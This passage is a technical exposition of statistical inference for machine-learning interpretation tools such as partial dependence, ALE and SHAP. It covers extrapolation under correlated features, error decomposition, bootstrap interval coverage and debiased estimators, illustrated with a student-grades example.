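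To estimate the curve, Laura adds six copies of the dataset in which every Portuguese grade is raised or lowered by 1, 2 or 3 points, reasoning that grades are noisy anyway. Laura then averages the network's predictions for all rows with a given grade. The estimated curve rises steeply only between grades 8 and 17. The copies make the averages more stable, but they also slightly change what the averages estimate. The average at grade 12 now includes students who actually scored between 9 and 15, with their other features unchanged. If Laura shifted the grades by much larger amounts, the result would approach the ordinary PD curve.

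Two errors separate the estimate from the truth. Model error arises because Laura applies the tool to f̂ rather than f0, and estimation error arises because she averages over a finite set of rows. Freiesleben and colleagues use resampling to calculate one band for estimation error alone and another for both errors together. Even the combined band is narrow between grades 8 and 17. Outside that range, where there are few students, it is wide, mostly because of model error. The combined band assumes that the learner is unbiased, which cannot be tested, and Freiesleben and colleagues warn that resampling may understate the variance.

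Laura arguably doesn't need the network for this question. The dataset contains the mathematics grades, so she could average them among students with the same Portuguese grade, or fit a smooth curve to those two columns. Freiesleben and colleagues largely agree. They recommend using a model when features are easy to collect but outcomes are expensive to collect or lie in the future, because predictions can then stand in for the missing outcomes. They advise against it when the researcher can compute the answer more reliably by other means.

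### Correlated features and extrapolation

Laura's conditional average evaluates the network only at realistic combinations of features, apart from the small shifts in grade. Ordinary PD can also evaluate it at unrealistic combinations. Hooker and colleagues give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where varying pregnancy independently of sex requires predictions for pregnant men.

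If the combinations never occur, as in the pregnancy example, Molnar and colleagues accept that the population PD may be undefined. More often the combinations are possible but very rare. The population PD then exists, but the fitted model estimates the relevant part of f0 from almost no data.

Hooker and colleagues isolate the second problem with a simulation in which the outcome equals x1 plus a little noise and x2 has no influence. Both features are uniform between 0 and 1, with a correlation parameter of 0.9. They trained 100 random forests, each on 200 observations, and averaged the predictions. Where there were data, the predictions roughly matched the true relationship, in which only x1 matters. In the corners with no data, they depended on both features.

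The cause is how trees predict where there are no data. At the point x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the true value is 1. No training case lies nearby, so the leaf that contains this point must extend far enough to include some. In some trees it extends along x2 to cases in which both features are high, and the prediction is close to 1. In others it extends along x1 to cases in which both are low, and the prediction is close to 0. The forest averages these trees, so its prediction falls in between. At the opposite corner, where the true value is 0, the forest's prediction is too high. As a result, the PD curve of x1 is too flat, and the curve of x2 rises although x2 has no effect.

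For neural networks trained on the same kind of data, Hooker and colleagues describe the problem as one of variance, since the predictions of 100 networks with 20 hidden units varied widely away from the data. The unbiasedness theorem helps little with either the forest or the networks. The forest violates the theorem's premise in the corners. The networks might come closer to satisfying it, but a researcher who has trained only one of them has a single draw from a wide distribution.

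Hooker and Mentch (2019) conclude in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, an earlier version of the same work, that PD misleads when correlated features are combined with flexible learners. They show that the PD slope of a fitted linear model is its coefficient even when the features are correlated, and in their simulations linear regression gave reliable results where forests and networks did not. The comparison favours linear regression, though, because the simulated f0 was linear. A linear model that fits a curved f0 well along the diagonal could be badly wrong in the corners.

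Restricting PD to realistic combinations of features is difficult. An analyst could draw each ICE curve only over the range in which similar cases exist, and Hooker and colleagues recommend marking that range. But averaging only those parts of the curves would compare cases with a low x2 at one end of the plot to cases with a high x2 at the other, so a difference due to x2 would look like an effect of x1. Hooker and colleagues also describe an alternative from Hooker's earlier work, which approximates f̂ by the sum of a function of x1 and a function of all the other features. It uses the two functions that minimize the squared error over the actual distribution of the data. This method avoids extrapolation but requires the analyst to estimate a second function of nearly as many features as the original model.

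Researchers disagree somewhat about whether ordinary PD should be used for inference at all. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that scientific inference ultimately requires conditional versions of the existing tools, because PD-style sampling generates unrealistic cases. Molnar and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, prefer conditional sampling when features are correlated but keep ordinary PD for some purposes, such as recovering the slopes of a linear f0. The second position seems more reasonable when the features are only weakly dependent, because few of the points used to compute a PD curve are then unrealistic, and the curve measures something different from the conditional average.

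### What the data cannot identify

ALE greatly reduces extrapolation, because it only moves each case to the edges of its own interval. In the earlier worked example, the two features are standard normal with correlation 0.9. If x1 is divided into 20 intervals with equal numbers of cases, those in the middle of the distribution are about 0.13 wide, and a case remains realistic when x1 changes by so little.

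The end intervals are much wider. In a sample of 1,000, the highest runs from about 1.6 to the largest observation, typically about 3.2. A case with x1 = 1.7 and x2 = 1.5 would move to x1 = 3.2, about four standard deviations from the usual x1 for that x2. More intervals would shorten these moves, but each interval would contain fewer cases, so its average would be noisier.

Even very short moves do not help when two features never vary separately. Suppose x1 always equals x2, as with the same temperature recorded twice, and measure both from their mean. Consider three models:

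- Model A predicts x1.
- Model B predicts x2.
- Model C predicts 2·x1 − x2.

In every case that can occur, x1 = x2 = x and all three models predict x. They therefore have the same error on any training or test set and cannot be told apart with any amount of data, but their explanations for x1 differ.

| Slope for x1 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| ALE | 1 | 0 | 2 |
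| Marginal SHAP value | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional average of the predictions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional SHAP value | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The PD slopes are the coefficients of x1, by Hooker and Mentch's result. For ALE, suppose a case has x1 = x2 = 0.52 and lies in an interval from 0.5 to 0.6. ALE moves x1 to each edge and leaves x2 at 0.52. Between the two edges, the prediction changes by 0.1 in model A, by 0 in B and by 0.2 in C. Dividing by the width of the interval gives slopes of 1, 0 and 2. Narrowing the interval shrinks the change in prediction proportionally, so the slopes stay the same. Any change in x1 alone, however small, moves the case off the line x1 = x2, where all the data lie, and the learner's defaults determine how the model behaves there.

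The data do determine the slope along the line. If both features rise together by one unit, all three models predict an increase of 1. The conditional average and conditional SHAP are the same for all three models because both evaluate the models only on the line. Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally because of the Shapley formula, so the equal split is not evidence that each feature contributes half.

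The example also shows why the continuity requirement of Freiesleben and colleagues matters. They measure the distance between two models by the difference in their predictions averaged over the population, so the distance between any two of models A, B and C is zero. A method that produces three different results for these models cannot be continuous. In this example, good predictions therefore guarantee an accurate conditional average but not an accurate PD or ALE curve.

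Real features are seldom identical, but strong correlation has nearly the same effect. Suppose f0(x) = x1, the noise has variance 1, and the two standardised features have a correlation of 0.99. Model B then has an expected test error of 1.02, compared with 1.00 for the correct model. A linear regression on 1,000 cases would estimate the slope of x1 with a standard error of about 0.22, compared with 0.03 if the features were uncorrelated, so the regression output would at least show that the slope is poorly estimated.

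A flexible model's curve comes with no such warning, and refitting the model may not produce one. When two identical features have a combined slope of one, ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients, gives each a coefficient of about one half, because an equal split minimises the penalty. Refits on new samples would agree almost perfectly on a slope of one half for x1, but this agreement would come from the penalty. To learn the separate slopes, a researcher needs cases in which the features differ, or outside knowledge that rules out some of the models. Otherwise, it is sensible to estimate only the features' combined slope.

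### Are machine-learning models only instruments for prediction?

Some philosophers of science have doubted that scientists can learn anything from machine-learning models beyond their predictions. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, Bailer-Jones and Bailer-Jones (2002) and Bokulich (2011) hold that such models are suitable only for prediction because their parameters are mere instruments without meaning. The issue was still open in 2022, when Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand introduced a special issue of *Minds and Machines* under the heading "Prediction Without Explanation?".

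The objection rests on a contrast between neural networks and traditional models. In Newton's description of two bodies attracting each other, every symbol stands for something, such as a mass or a distance, so a physicist can read the model part by part. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that neural networks can't be read this way. They describe a single unit in an image-recognition network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. They also cite experiments in which changing a unit associated with a concept did not affect the predictions in the way one would expect from that concept.

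According to Freiesleben and colleagues, Sullivan replied in 2020 that scientists can gain knowledge with such models as long as they can assess the "link uncertainty", the uncertainty about how the model connects to the phenomenon. This moves the dispute away from the model's inner workings, because a scientist could understand every line of a simple model and still have no evidence that it fits the phenomenon.

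Freiesleben and colleagues think that reply is broadly correct and try to specify the link. They argue that the individual parts of a network represent nothing, but the network as a whole approximates the optimal predictor, which is by definition a feature of the population. They add that traditional science also tolerates parts without a clear meaning, such as the wave function in physics. Rudin argues that science should use only models that people can interpret directly. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that an interpretable model does not solve the problem if it fits badly.

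The reply refutes the claim that meaningless parameters rule out inference, since neither the unbiasedness theorem nor the five steps refer to parameters. But it makes the link depend on how close the model is to f0, and predictive tests measure closeness only where there are data. Good test performance is direct evidence for the link when a question concerns only existing kinds of students, as Laura's does. It is much weaker evidence for a PD curve with strongly correlated features, because a model can predict very well without having learned anything about the feature combinations that the curve averages over.

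## How uncertain are partial dependence and ALE curves?

A curve drawn from one fitted model will differ from the population curve, and analysts usually show the likely size of this error as a band around the curve. Most bands reflect only part of the error. Heiß and colleagues split the expected squared error of PD and ALE curves into components, so analysts can identify which ones a given band includes.

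### Four sources of error

Suppose Laura trains a network on one sample of students and draws a curve by averaging the network's predictions over some rows. Four errors can make her curve differ from the population curve.

| Error | Cause | Size for PD | Size for ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bias | The learner's predictions are wrong on average over training samples | The learner's bias, averaged over the evaluated points | The bias in the prediction differences, added up along the feature |
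| Estimation bias | The averaging step misses the model's own exact curve on average | Zero on holdout data | Depends on the width of the intervals and on whether any are empty |
| Model variance | Another training sample would give another model | At most the average variance of the predictions | Limited by the variance of the prediction differences |
| Estimation variance | Other rows would give another average | Proportional to 1/n | Roughly proportional to K/n, with K intervals |

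The expected squared error at a given feature value is

(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

For PD, the estimation bias is zero on holdout data because those rows are independent of the model. The model was fitted to the training rows, so the theory can't rule out estimation bias when PD is computed on them. ALE can have estimation bias even on holdout data because a finite number of intervals only approximates the population curve, and the average difference can't be computed in an interval without any cases.

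The estimation variance of PD is the variance of the individual (ICE) curves at x, divided by the number of rows. In the earlier worked example, f(x) = x1 + x1·x2, the ICE curves at x1 = 2 have heights 2 + 2·x2, so their standard deviation is 2. With 400 rows, the standard error of the PD value is 2/√400 = 0.1. If the model has no interactions, the centred ICE curves coincide, so the centred PD curve has no estimation variance.

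If an ALE curve divides n cases into K intervals, each interval holds about n/K cases, so the variance of its average difference is proportional to K/n. The effect of K on the variance of the whole curve depends on the model. With a smooth function, doubling K halves the cases per interval but also halves each difference, which cuts the variance of the differences to a quarter. Each interval then contributes half as much variance, and because there are twice as many intervals, the total stays the same. In a tree model, predictions change in jumps, and each jump falls into one interval, however narrow the interval is. Doubling K therefore leaves half as many cases to estimate the average jump, which doubles the variance of the estimate. When Heiß and colleagues estimated ALE curves directly from a known smooth function with interactions, the error was closer to K/n in small samples and closer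 to 1/n in large ones.

### A case in which bias dominates

Heiß and colleagues tested their analysis on three artificial functions. One is f0(x) = x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are standard normal with correlation 0.9 and the other features have no effect. The x2²/2 term does not change the curves for x1, so they are the same as in the earlier example, and the population PD curve is again the straight line x1.

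They drew samples of 1,250 or 10,000 cases and added noise to the outcomes. They then trained XGBoost, an implementation of boosted trees, and a generalized additive model (GAM), which here adds up smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs. They tuned one version of each model for accuracy on new data and deliberately set another to overfit. They repeated each combination with 30 new samples and compared the resulting curves with the true curve at about 100 values of the feature.

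With 1,250 cases, of which 250 served as holdout data for the curve, the tuned XGBoost model's PD curve for x1 had a mean squared error of 0.3008. It consisted of the following parts:

| Component | Contribution to the squared error |
|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.2889 |
| Model variance | 0.0119 |
| Estimation variance | 0.0004 |

A mean squared error of 0.3008 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.55, which is large for a curve whose true height is 1 at one standard deviation above the mean. Variance accounts for only 0.0123, or 4%, of the mean squared error. A 95% interval based on the correct variance would extend about 0.22 to either side of the estimated curve, but the typical bias is 0.54, or 4.8 standard errors. Where the bias is that large, the interval contains the true value in about 0.2% of samples.

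More data reduces the error only slowly. With 10,000 cases, the variance fell to 0.0042 and the typical bias to 0.42. Because the standard error shrank faster than the bias, the bias grew to 6.5 standard errors, so an interval would have covered the true curve even less often. A likely cause of the bias is extrapolation into regions of the feature space without data, a problem that Hooker and colleagues found in random forests.

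The tuned GAM, given the same 1,250 cases, had a PD error of only 0.0089. However, its curves and surfaces can reproduce this particular f0 exactly, which a researcher with real data cannot count on. The XGBoost model's ALE curve was also much more accurate than its PD curve, with an error of 0.0471, because ALE hardly uses the empty corners.

### Training data, holdout data or cross-validation?

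Friedman and Apley used training data for their curves, while other researchers prefer holdout data in case the model has overfitted. Heiß and colleagues compared three procedures:

- Train the model on all n cases and average over the same cases.
- Train it on 80% of the cases and average over the other 20%.
- Use five-fold cross-validation: train five models, each on four fifths of the data, draw each model's curve from the remaining fifth, and average the five curves.

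For the tuned XGBoost model and x1, with 1,250 cases, the results were as follows.

| Procedure | PD error | PD variance | ALE error | ALE variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.2807 | 0.0113 | 0.0162 | 0.0088 |
| Holdout data | 0.3008 | 0.0123 | 0.0471 | 0.0263 |
| Cross-validation | 0.2950 | 0.0090 | 0.0315 | 0.0077 |

Using training or holdout data made little difference for PD. Heiß and colleagues found no systematic increase in bias from using training data, even with overfitted models. ALE estimates were clearly worse on holdout data, because spreading 250 cases over about 100 intervals leaves only two or three in each. With the overfitted XGBoost model, the estimation variance on holdout data was 0.4923 for ALE and 0.0020 for PD.

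Cross-validation usually gave the lowest variance, because it averages five models and uses every case once for the curve. The reduction was largest for overfitted models. For the overfitted XGBoost model, cross-validation cut the variance of the PD curve from 0.0817 on training data to 0.0505. But each of the five ALE curves is estimated from only a fifth of the cases, and in the table above the resulting bias outweighs the lower variance. Heiß and colleagues call cross-validation a robust alternative, which their results support for PD and for overfitted models. Training data look like the better choice for the ALE curve of a well-tuned model when the sample is small.

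These findings cover two kinds of learner and a few features, and the cross-validated curves have no formal theory yet. The findings also apply only to effect curves. Permutation feature importance (PFI), for example, requires holdout data because it measures prediction error, which is too low on training data.

### Intervals for one model and for refits

Molnar and colleagues give two intervals for PD. One treats the fitted model as fixed. With r rows, let PD(x) be the average prediction and s(x) the standard deviation of the r predictions at x. The interval is

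PD(x) ± t · s(x)/√r,

where t is the 97.5% quantile of the t-distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, about 1.96 for large r. It reflects estimation variance alone. For the tuned XGBoost curve, that is 0.0004 out of 0.3008. The interval is suitable for an audit of one particular model, and averaging over more rows can make it as narrow as the auditor likes.

The other interval includes model variance. The analyst trains the learner m times on resampled data, computes a PD curve from the rows left out each time, and averages the m curves. If PDd(x) is the curve from refit d and P(x) is the average, the estimated variance of P(x) is

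V(x) = (1/m + c) · Σ (PDd(x) − P(x))² / (m − 1),

and the interval is P(x) ± t·√V(x), now with m − 1 degrees of freedom. If every refit could use a fresh sample, c would be zero and V(x) would be the usual variance of a mean. With a single dataset, that would be too small, because the refits share observations. Molnar and colleagues therefore set c = n2/n1, where n1 is the number of cases used for training and n2 the number left out, a correction that Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003 for estimates of prediction error.

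With 15 refits, each trained on 63.2% of the data (also the average share of distinct cases in a bootstrap sample), 1/m is 0.067 and c is 0.368/0.632 = 0.582. The correction therefore raises the multiplier from 0.067 to 0.649 and makes the interval √(0.649/0.067) ≈ 3.1 times wider. If the 15 curves have a standard deviation of 0.10 at some x, the interval extends 0.055 to either side without the correction and 0.173 with it.

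If any two refitted curves have a correlation of ρ at x, the right multiplier is 1/m + ρ/(1 − ρ). Setting c = n2/n1 therefore assumes that ρ equals the share of cases left out, here 0.37. For a curve, ρ can easily be higher. Two random subsamples that each contain 63.2% of the data share on average 63.2% of their cases. Linear regression coefficients behave roughly like averages over the training cases, so their ρ should be about 0.63. Molnar and colleagues themselves call the correction rough, because it depends only on how many observations the refits share and not on which ones.

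### How often the intervals cover their target

To measure coverage, Molnar and colleagues simulated one linear process, with outcome x1 − x2 plus noise, and one non-linear process with four features. They trained linear regressions, single decision trees and random forests on 100 or 1,000 cases, with 15 refits each. They resampled the data either by bootstrap or by subsampling, which draws 63.2% of the cases without replacement. The table shows how often the nominal 95% PD intervals contained their target.

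| Learner | Bootstrap, uncorrected | Bootstrap, corrected | Subsampling, uncorrected | Subsampling, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 41–43% | 89–90% | 33–36% | 80–84% |
| Random forest | 38–39% | 86–87% | 35–36% | 83–84% |
| Decision tree | 54–59% | 96–98% | 47–51% | 91–95% |

Across all settings, bootstrap intervals covered the target in 38–59% of samples without the correction and in 86–98% with it. When every refit used fresh data, coverage was 95%, so the shortfall comes from refits sharing observations. A correlation of 0.63 implies coverage of about 32% without the correction and 78% with it, which is close to the results for linear regression with subsampling. Molnar and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for more cautious intervals, and about 15 refits. With fewer than 10, the intervals were wide and the average curve was unstable. Beyond 20, the intervals hardly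 narrowed, and coverage got worse as refits were added. Burk and colleagues offer the same correction for PFI in their software and likewise describe its coverage as improved but imperfect.

The target in this experiment was the learner's average curve, not the population curve. An interval for linear regression therefore counted as correct if it contained the average fitted line, even where that line differed from the population curve. In the non-linear process, for example, the outcome depends on x2 through −√(1 − x2), and at x2 = 1 the best straight line lies about 0.27 below the population curve. A corrected coverage of 90% for the learner's average curve carries over to the population curve only if the learner's bias is small compared with the standard error, as it is for the unbiased learner in the theorem on PD.

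Molnar and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which bias was negligible. The outcome was linear in five independent features, and the learners were linear regression and a Gaussian process, a flexible model that estimates the variance of its predictions. This time they calculated the population curve exactly. Corrected intervals from 15 subsampled refits contained the curve in 95–97% of samples. Intervals based on the models' own variance estimates leave out estimation variance, so they contained the curve in only 66–71% of samples for the Gaussian process and 34–35% for linear regression.

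That comparison makes the model-based intervals look worse than necessary. In a linear model, averaging over a limited number of rows moves the whole PD curve up or down without changing its slope. Centring the curve removes this error, so an analyst interested only in the shape would lose little by ignoring it.

Model-based intervals also avoid refitting the model. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) derives them for a type of boosted model with a separate curve for each feature. The model groups feature values into a few hundred bins, so computing an interval takes no longer for a million cases than for a thousand. The paper also gives intervals for the curve that a new model would produce from an independent dataset. These are √2 times as wide because both curves vary.

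### What the ordinary bootstrap adds

Cook, Gupton and colleagues (2021) use the ordinary bootstrap in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Dependence Functions and Shapley Values*. They repeat the training and PD calculation on many bootstrap samples and take the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, without dividing by the number of refits. With 15 refits, the corrected formula gives a standard error of only √0.649 ≈ 0.81 times that standard deviation. For linear regression, this difference would explain most of the gap between the 89–90% coverage in the table and the nominal 95%.

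Cook and colleagues simulated 3,000 cases in which the outcome has slopes of 1, −2, 10 and 0 with respect to four independent features. They computed the slope of each PD curve for a linear regression and for a boosted tree model.

| True slope | Linear regression (standard error) | Boosted trees (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 (0.01) | 0.62 (0.28) |
| −2 | −2.01 (0.01) | −1.55 (0.51) |
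| 10 | 10.02 (0.01) | 8.68 (1.45) |
| 0 | 0.00 (0.01) | −0.01 (0.10) |

For linear regression, the bootstrap standard errors almost match those from the textbook formula. A later version, *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values* (Cook, Modig and Palmer, 2024), calls the slope of a PD curve the partial marginal effect and applies it to any model.

The boosted trees' estimates of all three non-zero slopes are too close to zero, mainly because the curves flatten at the edges of the data. Every refit has the same bias, so the bootstrap can't reveal it. The true slopes still lie within two standard errors of the estimates, but only because those standard errors are at least 20 times as large as the ones for linear regression.

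### The wine-quality example

In an earlier version of their paper, Molnar and colleagues apply both kinds of interval to a real dataset of 1,599 wines, which covers their quality and physical and chemical features such as alcohol content and acidity. Over 15 bootstrap samples, random forests predicted quality with a mean squared error of 0.342, compared with 0.425 for linear regression and 0.456 for single trees. The researchers reused the 15 forests to compute the PD curve of alcohol, with corrected intervals, and compared it with the curve of a single forest.

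The band from the 15 forests was wider than the fixed-model band, especially at very low and very high alcohol contents, where the forests disagreed most. An analyst with only the single forest would have been overconfident in those regions. Evaluating that forest on more wines would have narrowed its band further without showing how another forest's curve would look.

The refits also changed the ranking of alcohol and sulphates, which had almost equal PFI in the single forest. Over the 15 forests, alcohol was more important, and the two intervals did not overlap. In the heart-disease data used in the published version, refitting smoothed out the small bump in the age curve, so Molnar and colleagues attribute the bump partly to chance in training the first forest.

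Nobody knows the population curve for alcohol, so the example cannot show whether the wider band covers it. The formulas also leave out some sources of uncertainty. Conditional versions of PD need a model of how the features depend on one another, and Molnar and colleagues do not include that model's error. Imputing missing values adds another error, which *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* includes in the framework.

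### Comparing ALE curves with those of random variables

*Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (Okoli, 2024) proposes methods for ALE, available as an R package. The confidence intervals come from one of two bootstraps. The data-only bootstrap keeps the fitted model and recalculates its ALE curve on each bootstrap sample. The model bootstrap retrains the model on each sample before calculating the curve. Since quantiles change from one sample to the next, both bootstraps use fixed ALE intervals from the full dataset so that the curves can be averaged.

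Okoli compares the data-only and model bootstraps on 160 schools, using a GAM to predict each school's average mathematics score. The data-only bands were narrow, and most became much wider with the model bootstrap. Okoli therefore requires the model bootstrap for small datasets but considers the data-only version sufficient for large ones, where the analyst has checked the model on separate data. This distinction is hard to defend for claims about the population. Checking a model on separate data measures how well it predicts, but a different training sample would still have produced a different model. That variation may be small in a large sample, but the data-only bootstrap doesn't measure it.

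To summarise a curve, Okoli defines two effect sizes in the units of the outcome:

- ALE deviation (ALED) is the average absolute height of the centred curve, with each interval weighted by its number of cases.
- ALE range (ALER) is the pair of the curve's lowest and highest values.

The normalised forms, NALED and NALER, first convert the curve's height to percentile points of the outcome, counted from the median. These points run from −50 at the lowest outcome in the data to +50 at the highest. For the schools' average socioeconomic status, ALED is 1.06 points on the mathematics test and ALER runs from −6.80 to 2.60. NALED is 12.7 and NALER runs from −45.6 to 32.7, so the poorest schools' predicted scores are close to the bottom of the distribution. The range depends on very few schools, because the lowest intervals contain only one or two each.

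ALED can't be negative, so even a feature that is pure noise has a positive ALED, and an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of an effect. Okoli compares each feature with artificial random variables that have no connection to the outcome. The p-value of an effect size is the share of random variables with an effect at least as large. The ALER band is the range around the median outcome that fully contains the curves of 95% of the random variables. Okoli divides each feature's range into confidence regions, according to whether the bootstrap interval is above the band, below it or overlapping it. For socioeconomic status, most of the curve overlaps the band. The exceptions are mainly low-status schools, where the curve lies below the band, and a few high-status schools, where it lies above.

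The null hypothesis is therefore that a feature's curve is no more extreme than one the same procedure would produce for unrelated noise, which differs from the hypothesis that the population ALE curve is flat. The random variables are independent of the other features as well as of the outcome, whereas a real feature with no effect of its own may be correlated with an important one. A model can attribute part of the important feature's effect to the correlated one, which could push its curve outside the band. Conversely, with 160 schools the band is wide, so a curve inside it may still reflect a real relationship.

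Okoli did not test coverage or the false-positive rate in a simulation with a known population curve. The only check is a random variable included in each dataset, and its results for the schools contradict each other. Its confidence region correctly overlaps the band over the whole range. But its ALED of 0.358 is nearly as large as the 0.376 for whether a school is public, and has a p-value of 0.000, which implies that almost no random variable would reach that size. Okoli chose the random seed because it gave interesting results, so the example cannot provide an error rate. Even so, if the p-values were accurate, a few tries would rarely produce one this small. Okoli also reports that in "informal tests" with several seeds, no random variable exceeded a NALED of 5. The one shown has a NALED of 4.8 and the public-school feature has 5.0, so this threshold hardly separates the two.

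### Pointwise and simultaneous bands

The bands of Molnar and colleagues are pointwise, so each interval is meant to have 95% coverage at one feature value chosen in advance. The probability that the band contains the whole curve is lower. If the errors at 20 grid points were independent, all 20 intervals would be correct in 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of samples. Errors at neighbouring points tend to have the same sign, so the actual probability is between 36% and 95%.

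A simultaneous band contains the entire curve in 95% of samples. To construct one, the analyst replaces the pointwise band's factor of 1.96 with a larger number. *Efficient estimation of subgroup treatment effects using multi-source data* (2024) does this for treatment effects in several subgroups. It draws one standard normal number per subgroup, records the largest absolute value, repeats this many times and takes the 95% quantile of the recorded values. For 20 independent points, the factor is about 3.0, so the band is about 50% wider than the pointwise one.

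A factor of 3.0 is larger than necessary because the errors along a PD or ALE curve are correlated. Simulating errors with the same correlations would give a smaller factor, but 15 refits are too few to estimate the correlations among dozens of grid points reliably.

The type of band matters when a researcher searches a curve for interesting places, such as the bump in the heart-disease curve. A pointwise interval at age 55 applies only to that age, and only if the researcher chose it before seeing the plot. *Fast and Fair Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Functional Parameters* (2019) notes that researchers often use simultaneous bands to find local differences, and proposes a band that spreads the permitted error evenly over the range. A 95% band of this kind is valid at about 97.5% for either half of the range alone, so a reader can interpret one part of the curve separately. *Simultaneous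 inference for additive regression* (2026) constructs simultaneous bands for the individual curves of an additive model and uses simulations to check their coverage of the true curves, excluding the outer tenth of the range at each end.

To compare a curve at two feature values chosen in advance, the analyst can calculate the difference within each refit and apply the corrected formula to those differences, without either type of band. This is often more precise, because any error that shifts the whole curve up or down cancels.

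A simultaneous band does not protect against bias. Around the tuned XGBoost curve for x1, the band would extend about 3 standard errors to either side, but the bias is typically 4.8 standard errors. Debiased estimators are designed to reduce the bias by adding a correction for the leading effect of errors in the fitted model.

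## Can bias correction give valid confidence intervals for SHAP and partial dependence?

Residuals, the differences between observed and predicted outcomes, contain information about a learner's bias that refitting the learner cannot reveal. Debiased estimators use them to cancel most of the bias. Most of the theory comes from causal inference, and it is easiest to follow for a single average.

### Why averaging predictions is not enough

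Suppose half of Laura's students live in towns and half in villages, and that 80% of the town students but 20% of the village students have internet at home. Suppose also that, among students with internet, the average mathematics grade is 12 in the towns and 10 in the villages. The population PD at "internet: yes" is then 11, because PD gives towns and villages equal weight.

A regularised model might pull both predictions halfway towards 11.6, the average grade of all students with internet. It then predicts 11.8 for towns and 10.8 for villages, and the PD estimate is 11.3, which is 0.3 too high. The overall average residual does not reveal this error. Among students with internet, the prediction is 0.2 too low for the 80% who live in towns and 0.8 too high for the 20% in villages, so the residuals average zero. Statisticians call the PD estimate a plug-in estimate because it plugs f̂ into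 the formula for the estimand.

Holdout data do not help either, because they affect the estimation bias but not the model's own bias in the error decomposition of Heiß and colleagues.

A larger sample helps only if the bias shrinks faster than the standard error, which is proportional to 1/√n. For SHAP, Whitehouse and colleagues point out that the plug-in would work only with a fitted model whose error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which is generally impossible even for a correctly specified parametric model. With a parametric model, textbook formulas can include the model's error in the standard error. Flexible learners usually have no such formula, and their errors shrink more slowly. An error of n^(−1/4), for example, is 10 times as large as 1/√n at 10,000 cases and 32 times as large at a million.

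### A correction for a simple average

To correct the PD estimate for internet access, Laura needs a second model, π̂, that predicts from a student's other features the probability of having internet. She then takes three steps:

1. Set internet to "yes" for all n students and average the predictions of f̂.
2. For each student who actually has internet, divide the residual by π̂.
3. Add up these weighted residuals, divide the sum by n, and add the result to the average from step 1.

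In symbols, with Ai = 1 for students who have internet and 0 for the others, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ [f̂(1, Xi) + (Ai/π̂(Xi)) · (Yi − f̂(1, Xi))].

Only one village student in five has internet, so each village student with internet gets a weight of 5 and represents five students. Town students with internet get a weight of 1.25. If π̂ is exact, the correction is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.25 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 × 0.8 = −0.3, which brings the estimate to the true value of 11.

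The second model does not have to be exact. If π̂ puts the probabilities at 75% and 25% instead of 80% and 20%, the corrected estimate is 11.09, so most of the bias is still gone. In general, the remaining bias is

E[(f̂ − f0) · (π̂ − π)/π̂],

where π is the true probability. Because this is a product of two errors, it is zero if either model is exactly right, a property known as double robustness. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than 1/√n, and the bias becomes negligible compared with the standard error. Functions such as f̂ and π̂, which the analyst has to estimate but does not ultimately care about, are called nuisance functions. A formula is Neyman orthogonal if small errors in the nuisance functions have no first-order effect on its average.

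The residuals should come from cases that were not used to train f̂. A model that fits its training outcomes exactly has residuals of zero on those cases, so the correction would be zero too. Cross-fitting avoids this while still using all the data. With five folds, the analyst trains both nuisance models on four fifths of the data, computes the terms in the sum for the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every case has a term. The standard error is the standard deviation of the n terms divided by √n.

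An error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) is attainable but not guaranteed. If f0 is known only to be twice differentiable in p features, the best guaranteed rate is n^(−2/(4+p)), which is fast enough for at most three features. *Shapley Curves* (Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle, 2022) applies this classical result to SHAP. With more features, the learner has to exploit additional structure in f0. If f0 is additive, for example, the error of a suitable additive model shrinks at the rate n^(−2/5) for any fixed number of features.

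### Intervals for the average size of SHAP values

According to Whitehouse and colleagues, there was previously no valid confidence interval for mean absolute SHAP. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) had provided intervals only for a different Shapley score, which measures predictive performance. Whitehouse and colleagues estimate E|φj(X)|^q, where φj is the marginal SHAP value of feature j under f0 and q is at least 1. This quantity is mean absolute SHAP when q = 1 and mean squared SHAP when q = 2.

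Mean squared SHAP is the easier of the two. The plug-in estimate is the average of φ̂(X)², where φ̂ is an estimate of the SHAP values. It needs two corrections, one for errors in φ̂ and one for errors in the model f̂ from which the analyst computes SHAP values. The corrected formula uses two independent observations, (X, Y) and (X′, Y′):

φ̂(X)² + 2φ̂(X)·[ψ(X, X′) − φ̂(X)] + α̂(X′)·[Y′ − f̂(X′)].

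Here ψ(X, X′) is the SHAP value of X when X′ is the only row that supplies values for the missing features. Its average over X′ is the SHAP value of X under f̂.

**Errors in φ̂.** Suppose for a moment that ψ used f0 instead of f̂. Its average over X′ would then be the true SHAP value φ, and the first two terms of the formula would average

2φ̂φ − φ̂² = φ² − (φ̂ − φ)².

The corrected formula's error is therefore the square of the error in φ̂. If φ = 1 and φ̂ = 0.9, the plug-in estimate is 0.81 and the corrected formula gives 0.99.

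**Errors in f̂.** The last term is a weighted residual, as in the internet example, and α̂ replaces 1/π̂ as the weight. The weight depends on how unusual a combination of feature values is. For each subset S of the features, it involves the density ratio

ωS(x) = p(xS)·p(x−S)/p(x),

where p stands for a probability density. The numerator describes people whose features in S come from one person and whose remaining features come from another, as in the SHAP calculation. The denominator describes real people.

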